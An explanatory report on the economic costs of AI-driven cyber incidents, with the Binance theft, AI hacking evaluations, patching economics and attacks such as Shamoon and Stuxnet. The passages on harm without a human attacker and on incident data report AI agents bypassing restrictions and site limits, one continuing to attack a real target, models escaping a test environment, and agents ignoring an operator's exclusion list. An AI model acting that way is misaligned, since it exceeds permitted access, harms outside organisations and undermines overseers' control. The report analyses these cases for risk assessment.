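# How AI-driven cyber incidents could destroy economic value and slow growth

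## What counts as a loss: wealth, output and growth

A cyber incident occurs when someone steals from, damages or stops computer systems, or when those systems fail by accident. A gang that locks a hospital's files for ransom causes one, as does an engineer whose faulty update grounds an airline. Companies have faced both kinds for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) changes the risk because current models can find software flaws and write code to exploit them with little human help, and because many companies now let AI systems operate their computers. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that AI-powered attacks could cost economies billions of dollars.

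A single estimate of cyber losses can combine stolen money, ruined equipment, lost sales, legal bills and a fall in the share price. Some of these losses make a country poorer, while others only make one company poorer. A few overlap, so adding them counts the same damage twice. Slower economic growth is a narrower kind of harm, and even a very large theft may barely affect growth.

### When an incident is AI-driven

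An incident is AI-driven if AI helped the attacker, found the flaw, or caused the harm itself. In the familiar case, a model helps the attacker by drafting a deceptive email, faking a face on a video call or writing malicious code.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, an exploit is a working way to abuse it, and a patch is an update that fixes the flaw. According to Surnow, companies using Mythos, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, discovered more than 10,000 vulnerabilities within a month of its release. Somebody has to check each one, write a patch and install it, and installation often means stopping the machines. This work costs money even if no criminal ever exploits the flaws, though it may well save more than it costs, since each patch removes a way for attackers to get in.

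In the remaining case, the AI system itself causes the harm, much as a careless employee might, and there need not be an attacker. For example, a company might let an AI agent change its customer database, and the agent might delete the records while trying to tidy them.

The loss attributable to AI in a cyber incident is the difference between the actual loss and the loss that would have occurred without AI. If the attack would have succeeded anyway, a little later and with more manual work, AI added little to the loss. Investigators can seldom establish what would have happened without AI, so the label "AI-driven" should be given less weight than it usually gets.

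### Wealth and output

Wealth is a stock, an amount that exists at a given moment. It includes the capital stock, meaning the machines, buildings, software and data that an economy uses to produce. Output is a flow, an amount that people produce over a period. It is usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP), the sum of value added across the economy. A firm's value added is its sales minus the inputs it bought.

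An incident can reduce wealth or output without much affecting the other. A two-day shutdown that leaves every machine intact reduces output but not capital. An attacker who wipes an archive that nobody was using destroys wealth, at least on paper, without interrupting production.

When an incident destroys wealth and also reduces output, adding the two losses can count the same loss twice. For example, a data centre worth $10 million might earn its owner $1 million a year after running costs. If an attacker ruins it and the owner takes a year to rebuild it, the loss is the $10 million cost of rebuilding plus $1 million in missed earnings. If the owner never rebuilds it, the total loss is $10 million, because the data centre's value already includes its future earnings and adding them again would make the estimate too high.

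The fall in a company's market value after a cyberattack can be larger than the loss to the economy. Surnow notes that small attacks cause brief dips in share prices, while major ones can depress a company's value for a long time. Investors price shares on the future profits they expect, so the fall already includes the downtime, fines and lost customers they foresee. Some of those customers will move to competitors, and their business is not lost to the economy.

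### Transfers and destruction

A transfer is wealth that changes hands without being destroyed. The clearest example is the payment in a ransomware attack, in which malicious software locks a victim's data and the criminals demand money for its release. Surnow lists payments of $4.4 million by the fuel carrier Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million by the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million by the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026. Each payment moved wealth from the victim to the criminals and left the world's total wealth unchanged. The waste came from halted operations and the hours that staff, lawyers and technicians spent on recovery.

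The cost of most incidents includes both transfers and resources used up. After the data breach at Equifax, an American consumer credit company, the immediate costs were $221.5 million, according to Surnow. Legal settlements added between $575 million and $700 million, and court-ordered security improvements cost at least $1 billion. The settlements, about a third of the roughly $1.8 billion total, are largely a transfer from Equifax's owners to other people. The security improvements used engineers and equipment that could have made something else, though Equifax presumably got safer systems in return. Only part of the total therefore counts as destroyed value.

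Whether a transfer such as a ransom counts as a loss depends on whose wealth is measured. A ransom that one American pays another does not reduce total American wealth, but the same ransom paid to a gang abroad does, even though nothing was destroyed and American GDP may not change. Transfers also encourage further attacks, draw capable programmers into crime, and push potential victims to spend on protection. Over many years, these responses may well cost more than the destruction in any single theft.

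### Why GDP is a poor measure of damage

GDP measures what people produce in a quarter or a year, so it does not directly count the loss of wiped data or ruined machines. Under the international rules for national accounts, statisticians record the sudden destruction of an asset as a change in the balance sheet instead. Net domestic product also misses most of this loss, because it subtracts only ordinary ageing and expected breakage. The damage lowers GDP later, and only if losing the asset reduces production.

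Repairs can raise GDP, but security spending does not always do so. A firm with sales of 100 and bought inputs of 60, for example, has value added of 40. After a scare, it hires a security company for 2. If its sales stay the same, its value added falls to 38, the security company's rises by 2 (assuming that company buys no inputs), and GDP is unchanged.

Suppose instead that the firm replaces its wrecked servers for 2, or buys software it will use for several years. Statisticians treat that purchase as investment, and GDP rises by 2 if domestic suppliers had idle people and machines to meet the order. The same holds when a government hires more defenders, because its spending on them counts as final output. If people and machines were already fully employed, the repair work displaces other work and GDP stays the same, even though part of the year's work only restores what was lost.

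A thriving security industry is weak evidence about the economy as a whole. Surnow reports that shares in CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Palo Alto Networks, Okta and Fortinet all rose in the months after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme built around Mythos. Shareholders gained wealth, while the companies' customers bought protection they would rather not have needed.

GDP also misses harm that has no price, such as the exposure of someone's medical history or an afternoon spent on hold to a bank. Short interruptions barely show in quarterly figures when firms make up the lost production later in the same quarter. But GDP is still the right measure for judging whether incidents reduce what an economy produces from year to year, because that requires measuring lost production, which a tally of stolen or ruined assets does not do.

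### A bad year, a lower level and slower growth

A level effect reduces the size of output, while a growth effect reduces the rate at which output grows. The two look similar at first, but the loss from a growth effect gets larger the longer growth stays slow.

Suppose output is 100 today and grows 2% a year, so that after *t* years it is 100 × 1.02^*t*. An incident in year 1 could reduce output in three ways. It could lower output by 1 unit that year, after which the economy recovers fully. It could permanently lower output to 1% below its old path, with growth still at 2%. Or it could permanently lower growth by 0.1 percentage points, to 1.9%.

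| | Output in year 1 | Output in year 30 | Shortfall in year 30 | Total lost over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 102.0 | 181.1 | none | none |
| Loss of 1 in year 1, full recovery | 101.0 | 181.1 | none | 1 |
| Permanent 1% fall | 101.0 | 179.3 | 1.0% | 41 |
| Growth of 1.9% instead of 2% | 101.9 | 175.9 | 2.9% | 68 |

The temporary and permanent losses look the same in year 1, because output is 101.0 in both cases. In year 2, a full recovery means output grows by 3% and returns to its old path, so a bad year for growth is followed by an unusually good one. If the loss is permanent, growth returns to 2% but output stays below its old path.

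Slower growth causes the smallest loss of the three at first. The first-year shortfall of 0.1 is smaller than many of the revisions statisticians make to their own figures. In year 11, its yearly loss overtakes that of the permanent 1% fall, and after 30 years output is about 3% lower. The totals in the table are plain sums. Discounting later losses, which means giving them less weight than present ones, would narrow the gap between 41 and 68 without changing the pattern.

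If cyber incidents destroy 1% of output every year, output stays 1% below its potential but grows just as fast, which is called a level effect. A large yearly bill for cybercrime therefore does not prove that growth has slowed. Growth slows only if the share of output lost keeps rising, by about 0.1 percentage points a year to match the last row of the table, or if incidents weaken the sources of growth, for instance by discouraging firms from investing or adopting new technology.

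### The Binance theft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, where customers trade and store digital coins. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that they moved 233 million units of one coin, XRP, out of five internet-connected wallets in four minutes, then took bitcoin and other coins. The FBI blames a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor and has watched it convert the loot mainly into ether, another cryptocurrency, according to Greig's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). North Korea rejects the accusation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*, a Reuters account of the company's findings.

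For the world as a whole, the theft was a transfer. It destroyed no coins, and whoever holds them can still spend them unless someone blocks the account. Some of the haul was in stablecoins, tokens that their issuers promise to redeem for a dollar and can freeze. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, counted about $2.5 billion frozen and a net loss of $3.8 billion. Binance's later figure of $2.85 billion frozen, which EconoTimes describes as still subject to verification, would reduce the net loss to about $3.5 billion.

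The victims' loss was real, and the company bore it. In its *Security Incident Update*, published within hours, Binance promised to cover everything its customers had lost. Binance (2026) then named the sources of the money: part of its emergency fund for users, part of an insurance fund for its futures business, and its corporate treasury. It had replaced 98% of the affected coins by 31 October. This left it with smaller reserves against future losses. Brooks (2026) reports in *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full* that the emergency fund held about $500 million by early December.

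Hardly any of this shows up in GDP. When Binance bought $6 billion of coins to replace the stolen ones, it bought existing assets, so apart from dealers' fees the purchase added nothing to output. The theft did disrupt some production. The exchange suspended deposits and withdrawals, reopening withdrawals in the main currencies after about two days, and EconoTimes reports that it rebuilt the affected wallet system and its internal AI tools and replaced devices. Engineers and federal investigators also had to spend time on the case instead of other work. The disruption, repairs and diverted labor are the true resource costs, and they are probably a small fraction of the $6.3 billion headline sum. Even that full sum is less than a hundredth of one percent of annual world output, which is well over $100 trillion.

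The largest figure connected with the theft is the fall in bitcoin's total value, which few people would call a cost. Bitcoin's price fell 3.2% that evening, to under $79,000 (Huamani, 2026, *Binance flags 'potential security issue,' says approximately $6.3 billion impacted*). With about 20 million bitcoins in existence, that is a paper loss of around $50 billion, about eight times the theft, though other news may also have moved the price. The fall reduced people's wealth but not the world's capacity to produce goods and services.

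The transfer could still lead to further losses. Radcliffe notes in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that American agencies have repeatedly warned that stolen cryptocurrency pays for North Korea's weapons programmes. If the money funds weapons that cause destruction or force other countries to arm, the eventual cost could be large, and it would not be counted in the value of the theft.

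AI's part in the theft was smaller than much of the coverage suggested. It first came up in June, when a Binance engineer looking for an AI coding product clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed a doctored copy of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software. Landymore (2026) based the headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were "Vibe Coding"* on this episode. But AI served only as bait, and Binance noticed the infection and replaced the machine. The attackers kept their knowledge of who worked on the wallets.

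In September a fake recruiter persuaded another engineer to download a coding test that contained malicious code. On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of two wallet developers. On one device they found a credential that let them deploy software inside Binance's systems, and they struck nine days later. Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, notes in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the step on 20 October is the only documented use of AI in the attack, and that the AI belonged to Binance. He says none of the remaining steps, from the poisoned installer to the reused passwords, required an AI model.

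Others see a larger role for AI in the theft. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded to it by saying that "AI is just making hacking so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) presents this remark as blaming AI for the breach. Roberts finds no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack, but infers from its speed and the scattering of funds across thousands of wallets that the thieves at least used AI to improve their methods. That may be true, but speed alone is weak evidence, because ordinary scripts can also move coins through thousands of wallets quickly.

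The theft was AI-driven in the sense that an AI tool helped the attackers at one step. There is no sign that AI found a software flaw for them or that an AI system caused the harm on its own. The attackers already controlled a computer inside the company by 20 October, and they might have been able to reach the wallet developers by another route. Attributing the whole $6.3 billion to AI would require evidence that they could not have done so.

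## How AI changes the number and severity of cyber incidents

The yearly cost of cyberattacks depends on how often attackers try, how often they get in and how much each break-in costs. As an average over many years:

expected yearly loss = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts a year on the companies of a small country, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of success to 3%, the loss triples to $30 million, though neither change looks alarming by itself. If defenders then use AI to cut the chance of success from 3% to 1%, the loss returns to $10 million despite the extra attempts.

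### Attempts

Profit-seeking attackers will attempt an attack whenever they expect it to bring in more than it costs, and AI has made attempts cheap. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, estimates the computing cost of one complete attack at $5,000 to $10,000 with Anthropic's Mythos. The estimate is about a fifth of that with other leading models, and as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest.

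With a 2% chance of success, a $5,000 attempt pays only if the attacker expects to get more than $250,000 from a victim. If an attempt costs $50, the threshold drops to $2,500, which makes a dentist's office worth attacking. The real threshold probably falls by less, because a cheap model succeeds less often and criminals must still negotiate with victims, launder the money and avoid arrest.

Lack of skill used to keep many people from carrying out cyberattacks. Researchers at the American institute RAND argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it no longer does. They also saw one AI model build on a different model's progress in a target system, which saved time and money.

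A campaign in August 2026 illustrates how large an attack one person can now carry out. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter from the investment firm a16z, relays the security company GreyNoise's account of it. A single operator directed a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program that schools and offices use, and the agents broke into their first victim in under four hours. GreyNoise counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The operator relied on a cheap open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

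If the extra attempts fall mostly on small victims, the average loss per success goes down. In the example above, suppose the 1,000 additional attempts hit organisations that lose only $100,000 each. The yearly loss then rises to $18 million instead of $30 million. The number of attacks can therefore grow much faster than the damage.

### Chance of success

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, measures how well models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 Mythos became the first model to take over one of them, a small and weakly defended network. AISI then built a harder one, Zero Energy, and published the results in December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the new network as having stronger security controls and no route planted for the models to find.

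In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network without human help in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin adds that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to resist attack for much longer.

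The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that restrict such use in the public versions. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). Even setting that aside, 12 successes in 12 runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate of around 80%, and that rate would apply only to this network. The result is strong evidence that the model can find its own way through a well-built network that nobody is guarding, but much weaker evidence that it could do the same at a company whose staff would notice and respond.

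The models may have improved least at evading detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model scored 52% on this, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 100% on simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's view that both Astra models meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI defines this level as the ability to attack hardened systems from little more than a stated goal, or to exploit previously unknown flaws in many of them unaided. The two testers may have meant different things by "hardened".

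Developers can restrict who uses their best models, but they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Its leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from that much earlier. If the gap holds, people will be able to download a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra in cybersecurity by about the middle of 2027.

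AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months earlier in 2026. Epoch's later figure is at the upper end of the 2026 range, so it gives no sign that the gap is still closing. The open models are also much cheaper to run, and users can easily bypass their safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

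An attack is also more likely to succeed if it arrives before the victim has installed a patch. Publishing a patch reveals the flaw, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Microsoft puts the median time from the discovery of a flaw to a usable exploit at under 24 hours (Blake, 2026, *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds*). A company that installs updates once a month may have been safe enough when writing an exploit took weeks, but it now spends most of the month exposed.

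Many attacks begin by deceiving a person. Blake cites two security companies, KnowBe4 and SlashNext, which find that most deceptive emails contain AI-generated text and lack the clumsy grammar that used to give them away. These findings show that criminals use AI to write the emails, but not that more recipients are deceived.

### Loss per success

Once inside a network, an AI agent can move between machines faster than a human intruder. A break-in that might have compromised one laptop can then compromise the whole network before anyone reacts. AISI's tests are relevant here because the models had to find a complete route through the network, not just a first foothold. But defenders can also use AI to spot intruders sooner and restore systems faster, both of which reduce the loss.

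Blake reports that IBM's 2026 survey put the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, 12% more than a year earlier. Part of that increase reverses a fall in the previous edition. IBM's 2024 average was $4.88 million, so the cost rose by only about 2% over two years, less than inflation. These figures show no sign that AI is making the typical breach much more expensive.

However, the typical breach may be a poor guide to total losses. Cyber losses have a heavy tail, which means a few extreme events make up much of the total. The $6.3 billion taken from Binance is more than 1,200 times IBM's figure for the average breach. AI could greatly raise total losses by making the largest incidents slightly more common, even if the typical breach stayed the same.

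### Why it matters whether incidents happen together

If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of a shutdown that costs $10 million, their combined expected loss is $100 million a year, whether or not the shutdowns are related. If the shutdowns are independent, about ten companies shut down in a typical year, and a year with 25 or more shutdowns would occur less than once in 10,000 years. If all 1,000 companies instead depend on one program and shut down together when it fails, they lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year.

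An economy copes much better when ten companies stop work than when a thousand do, because competitors can take over the ten companies' business. When a thousand stop at once, few competitors are left to take the orders, and all the victims need the same technicians in the same week. The same average of $100 million a year can therefore correspond to very different losses of output, which the formula alone does not capture.

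AI may make cyber incidents more likely to happen together, because attackers can use a new exploit against thousands of organisations before most have installed the patch. When the August campaign began in earnest, attackers compromised 11 organisations within 26 seconds. Older malware also spread quickly by itself, but AI agents can adjust their approach to each victim. Defenders are also coming to depend on the same suppliers. In the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026), the European Central Bank (ECB) warns that heavy reliance on a small group of outside providers adds to the risk from rising cyber threats.

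The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, regards the new models as a source of systemic risk, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). The ESRB's own analysis, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), treats common exposures separately from the increase in attacks. It is right to separate them because a country could see fewer attacks and still suffer larger losses in a bad year.

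### Do the costs favour attackers?

Aldasoro and colleagues think AI may help attackers more than defenders. A defender must protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Suppose a company has 100 systems, each with a 1% chance of being broken into during the year. If the chances are independent, the company has a 63% chance of at least one break-in. If AI doubles the risk for each system to 2%, that chance rises to 87%. If the company instead uses AI to halve the risk for each system to 0.5%, the chance is still 39%.

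The ECB's *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn and colleagues, 2026) adds some disadvantages that banks face as regulated businesses. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), attackers can use cheap agents, while banks pay for the most advanced models, follow rules about using them and take decisions more slowly. Unequal access makes this worse. Chinese models, which are generally much cheaper and often free to download, matched Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests within four months of its release, though not on the hardest ones. Wendelborn and colleagues expect the imbalance to put defenders at a disadvantage, at least in the near term.

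An intruder needs only one way in to gain a first foothold, but usually has to take many further steps to reach anything valuable, and a defender who notices any of them can stop the attack. With ten steps and a 10% chance of detection at each, the intruder stays unnoticed only 35% of the time. AISI's December test didn't measure this because it had no defenders watching for the intruder. The RAND researchers want future tests to include active defenders for this reason. Until testers do that routinely, the case that attackers will have a lasting advantage rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

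If an attacker can pay $168 for a model to search a network for weaknesses, the company that owns the network can pay for the same search and fix what it finds. Software makers are in an even better position, because they can search their code before anyone else sees it. Aldasoro and colleagues report that monthly security fixes in Firefox rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos. In two weeks, staff at the AI Security Institute, working with a range of models, found and fixed several problems in the institute's own cloud systems, including a previously unknown misconfiguration that would have let intruders impersonate other users.

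Formal verification can prove that a program has no flaws of a particular kind, which finding flaws one at a time cannot do. An engineer states a property, such as "this program never reads memory it should not", and writes a mathematical proof that the code has it. A small program then checks the proof. This work used to be slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

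The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (2025) that AI would change these economics. An AI model's mistakes matter little here, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model tries again. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, the shared components programmers use to build larger programs. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs before the proof succeeded.

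These proofs cover only the properties that someone specified, and some hold only for inputs up to a fixed size. They also do not prevent attackers from stealing passwords or tricking employees. Perfectly verified wallet software would not have stopped the Binance thieves, who used a stolen credential.

### Who gains first, and who gains later

Attackers probably benefit from a new AI model before defenders do, because they can use it on the day they get it, while defenders have to find the flaw, write the patch, test it and persuade every user to install it. The print-management campaign exploited flaws that had been public for only four days, and in October attackers were probing two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind most websites, before a fix was available. Organisations that update slowly, such as factories with old control systems or schools without technical staff, are the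 most exposed.

Defenders have better prospects later, at least for software that someone actively maintains, because the number of flaws should shrink if AI finds old ones faster than programmers create new ones. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether Firefox's burst of fixes will fade as the bugs run out or continue as better models find more. AI also writes a growing share of new code, and nobody yet knows whether that code will contain fewer flaws.

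In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, the software company Galois argues that AI could let developers prove their code free of whole classes of flaw, instead of racing to patch flaws before attackers exploit them. Galois specialises in formal methods, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument seems plausible for widely used components, where one proof protects millions of users. It is much less plausible for the customised and half-forgotten software inside an ordinary company.

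The market may not deliver these gains quickly. Aldasoro and colleagues note that when a company finds a flaw in shared code, it pays for the search but everyone who runs the code benefits, so companies search less than they should. The BIS paper *When machines attack* reports that regulators have mostly kept their existing rules and asked banks to patch and recover faster. It concludes that AI leaves the foundations of good defence unchanged but requires defenders to act much faster.

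### Harm without a human attacker

An AI agent can also cause an incident that nobody intended. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes several such cases. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

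Anthropic had already disclosed more serious cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. One of the three models kept attacking after it recognised that the target was real, while the newest stopped.

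These events occurred in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Neither figure measures how often such events would occur in ordinary office use. In the hacking exercises, Claude was told to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards. An office agent has no such instructions, but it may have direct access to valuable systems.

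The expected-loss formula still applies if we count tasks instead of attempts. If companies give AI agents a billion tasks a year and one in a million goes badly wrong, there will be 1,000 incidents a year. The cost of these incidents depends on what the agents have permission to change. Companies can control those permissions far more easily than they can control criminals.

Deliberate attacks can also go further than the attacker intended. In the August campaign, the operator gave the agents a list of 28 countries to avoid, but they did not follow it. A criminal who loses control of an attack may do damage that brings no profit, so victims cannot count on the attacker's self-interest to limit their losses.

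### What the incident data show so far

The evidence for greater capability is much stronger than the evidence for greater damage. Aldasoro and colleagues report a significant jump in confirmed data breaches in 2025, based on figures from the telecoms company Verizon, and a growing share that involved automated action. But Mythos and its successors appeared after 2025, so they cannot have caused the jump. Aldasoro and colleagues also warn that the figures are incomplete and are better evidence of the type of incident than of the tools used, since attackers do not report their tools.

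Most of the newer figures are counts of software flaws. Researchers published about ten critical vulnerabilities a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. Some of this increase may reflect better defence, because users can learn about and fix a published flaw. The count also rises as the software industry grows and as more people look for flaws.

The ECB's attack data have different gaps. EconoTimes notes that they come from a database of publicly reported attacks that had a political dimension or involved critical infrastructure. The database leaves out many for-profit ransomware attacks, which are a large part of the attacks companies suffer. Its compilers widened their criteria in February 2023, which may explain part of the later rise. Recent months also look quieter than they were because reports arrive late.

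Individual cases show that AI-run attacks now happen outside the laboratory. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists a large espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 and suspected Chinese operations in August 2026 against several government organisations in an Asian country. It also includes the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber defence, draws dramatic conclusions from these cases, but its short list of intrusions does not measure the total damage.

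Some incidents never enter the data because the victims don't notice them. Claude broke into three organisations during tests that Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic reached two of them before publishing, and neither had noticed the break-in.

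## Destroyed capital: data, software and machines

An attack through a computer network, or an accident, can destroy data, installed software, the computers that hold them, and the machines that computers control. The size of the loss depends mainly on whether the owner has a copy or a spare, so the purchase price of these assets is a poor guide to it.

| What the incident destroys | How the owner replaces it | Rough time |
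|---|---|---|
| Data | Restore a backup, or collect the data again | Hours to weeks with a backup, sometimes never without one |
| Installed software | Reinstall it from the supplier's copy or the firm's own | Under an hour for one machine, weeks for a large company |
| Computers | Wipe and reuse them, swap parts, or buy new ones | Days to weeks, if sellers have stock |
| Industrial equipment | Repair it, fit a spare, or order a new machine | Days with a spare, months or years for machines built to order |

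Suppose that each day an insurance company's staff produce records that would cost $100,000 to recreate. If the company copies everything each night, an attacker who wipes its main systems destroys at most a day's work, and technicians can restore the rest. If the attacker also wipes the backups, recreating five years of records (about 1,250 working days) would cost $125 million. Much of that work would be impossible, because nobody remembers the details of a claim from four years ago. A backup that an intruder can reach from the main network may therefore be worth very little.

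Software is usually easier to replace than data, because the same program runs on many machines and wiping one copy leaves the others intact. The exceptions are programs that a company wrote for itself and keeps in only a few places.

A spare part serves the same purpose for a machine as a backup does for data, but it costs far more. A spare turbine, for example, costs as much as the one it would replace, so companies keep spares for only some of their machines. Storing another copy of a database is cheap enough that they can back up nearly all their data.

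### Shamoon at Saudi Aramco

On 15 August 2012, malware called Shamoon hit Saudi Aramco, the state company that runs all of Saudi Arabia's oil production. It stole passwords, wiped data and stopped computers from restarting, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Saudi Aramco and RasGas*. The Council reports that American intelligence sources blamed Iran, and it puts the number of wiped computers at about 35,000. Aramco's own figure was about 30,000, according to Al Defaiya's *Cyber Attack Damaged 30,000 Saudi Aramco Computers* (2012).

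CNN's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015) recounts that Aramco's staff went back to typewriters and fax machines, and that the company had to turn away tank trucks because it could not handle the payments. Aramco restored its main internal network by 27 August. Cybereason's *Shamoon*, a security company's retelling, says that executives thought cleaning the infected machines would take too long, so they flew employees to factories in Southeast Asia to buy 50,000 new hard drives off the production line.

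The destroyed capital was small for a company of this size. Replacing all 35,000 computers at $1,000 each would have cost $35 million. Aramco supplied about a tenth of the world's oil, worth roughly $1 billion a day at 2012 prices, so the computers were worth less than an hour of production. Aramco said production continued because it ran on isolated networks. Al Defaiya also states that the attack destroyed the hardware of about 85% of the company's devices. This is hard to reconcile with malware that works by erasing disks, and most of the machines would probably have run again with a clean or new drive.

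Aramco recovered quickly partly because it was rich and few others were trying to buy hard drives that week. If a thousand companies had needed 50,000 drives each, most of them would have had to wait.

### Machines driven beyond their limits

Software usually keeps industrial machines within their limits on speed, temperature and pressure. To break a machine, an attacker needs control of that software, enough engineering knowledge to pick a harmful command, and a way past the safety devices that would otherwise stop the machine.

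In 2007, the US Department of Homeland Security and the Idaho National Laboratory set out to wreck a 27-ton, 2.25-megawatt diesel generator in a test called Aurora, according to Control Engineering's *Throwback Attack*. A generator connected to a grid has to turn in step with it. The testers opened the circuit breaker between the two, let the generator drift out of step and closed the breaker again, so that the grid forced the generator abruptly back into step. The diesel engine seized, the coupling broke, and the laboratory scrapped the whole unit, according to Control Global's *aurora is real and still not being addressed*. The same article notes that the testers did not attack over the internet. Aurora showed that switching commands can ruin a large machine, but not how easily an outsider could send them.

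Stuxnet is the best-known real attack of this kind. The malware, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of the centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz in Iran. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) estimated in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. These centrifuges often broke anyway, but more broke than the analysts expected.

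Their institute's later report, quoted in Iran Times, estimated that 9,000 centrifuges were installed at Natanz and that routine operation had broken another 1,000, about as many as Stuxnet had destroyed. Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion, but Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Limited materials for replacements made the loss more serious. Iran may have had enough for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total, so after both sets of losses it could build perhaps 1,000 to 4,000 more.

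Much less is public about the attack on a German steel mill that the BSI, Germany's information security office, reported in December 2014. The attackers used deceptive emails to steal passwords, then moved from the office network into the production network. Control components failed one after another until the operators could not shut down a blast furnace properly. PBS's *Cyber Attack on German Steel Mill Leads to ‘Massive’ Real World Damage* reports no injuries. According to De Tomas Colatin's *Steel mill in Germany (2014)*, the German government never disclosed the extent of the damage, so the "massive" damage in the PBS headline could be anything from a costly repair to a ruined furnace.

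Both attacks required people who understood the particular industrial process. Stuxnet's makers also had to get their code into a plant with no internet connection. That combination is probably the main reason the list of serious physical cases is so short.

### Cruder attacks since 2024

More recent attackers have often needed much less skill. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, the attackers logged in to many of the farms' controllers with default passwords. On one common model, they installed corrupted firmware (the software built into a device) that made the controllers restart endlessly. Grid operators lost remote contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating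 electricity. Security software blocked the malware at the heating plant.

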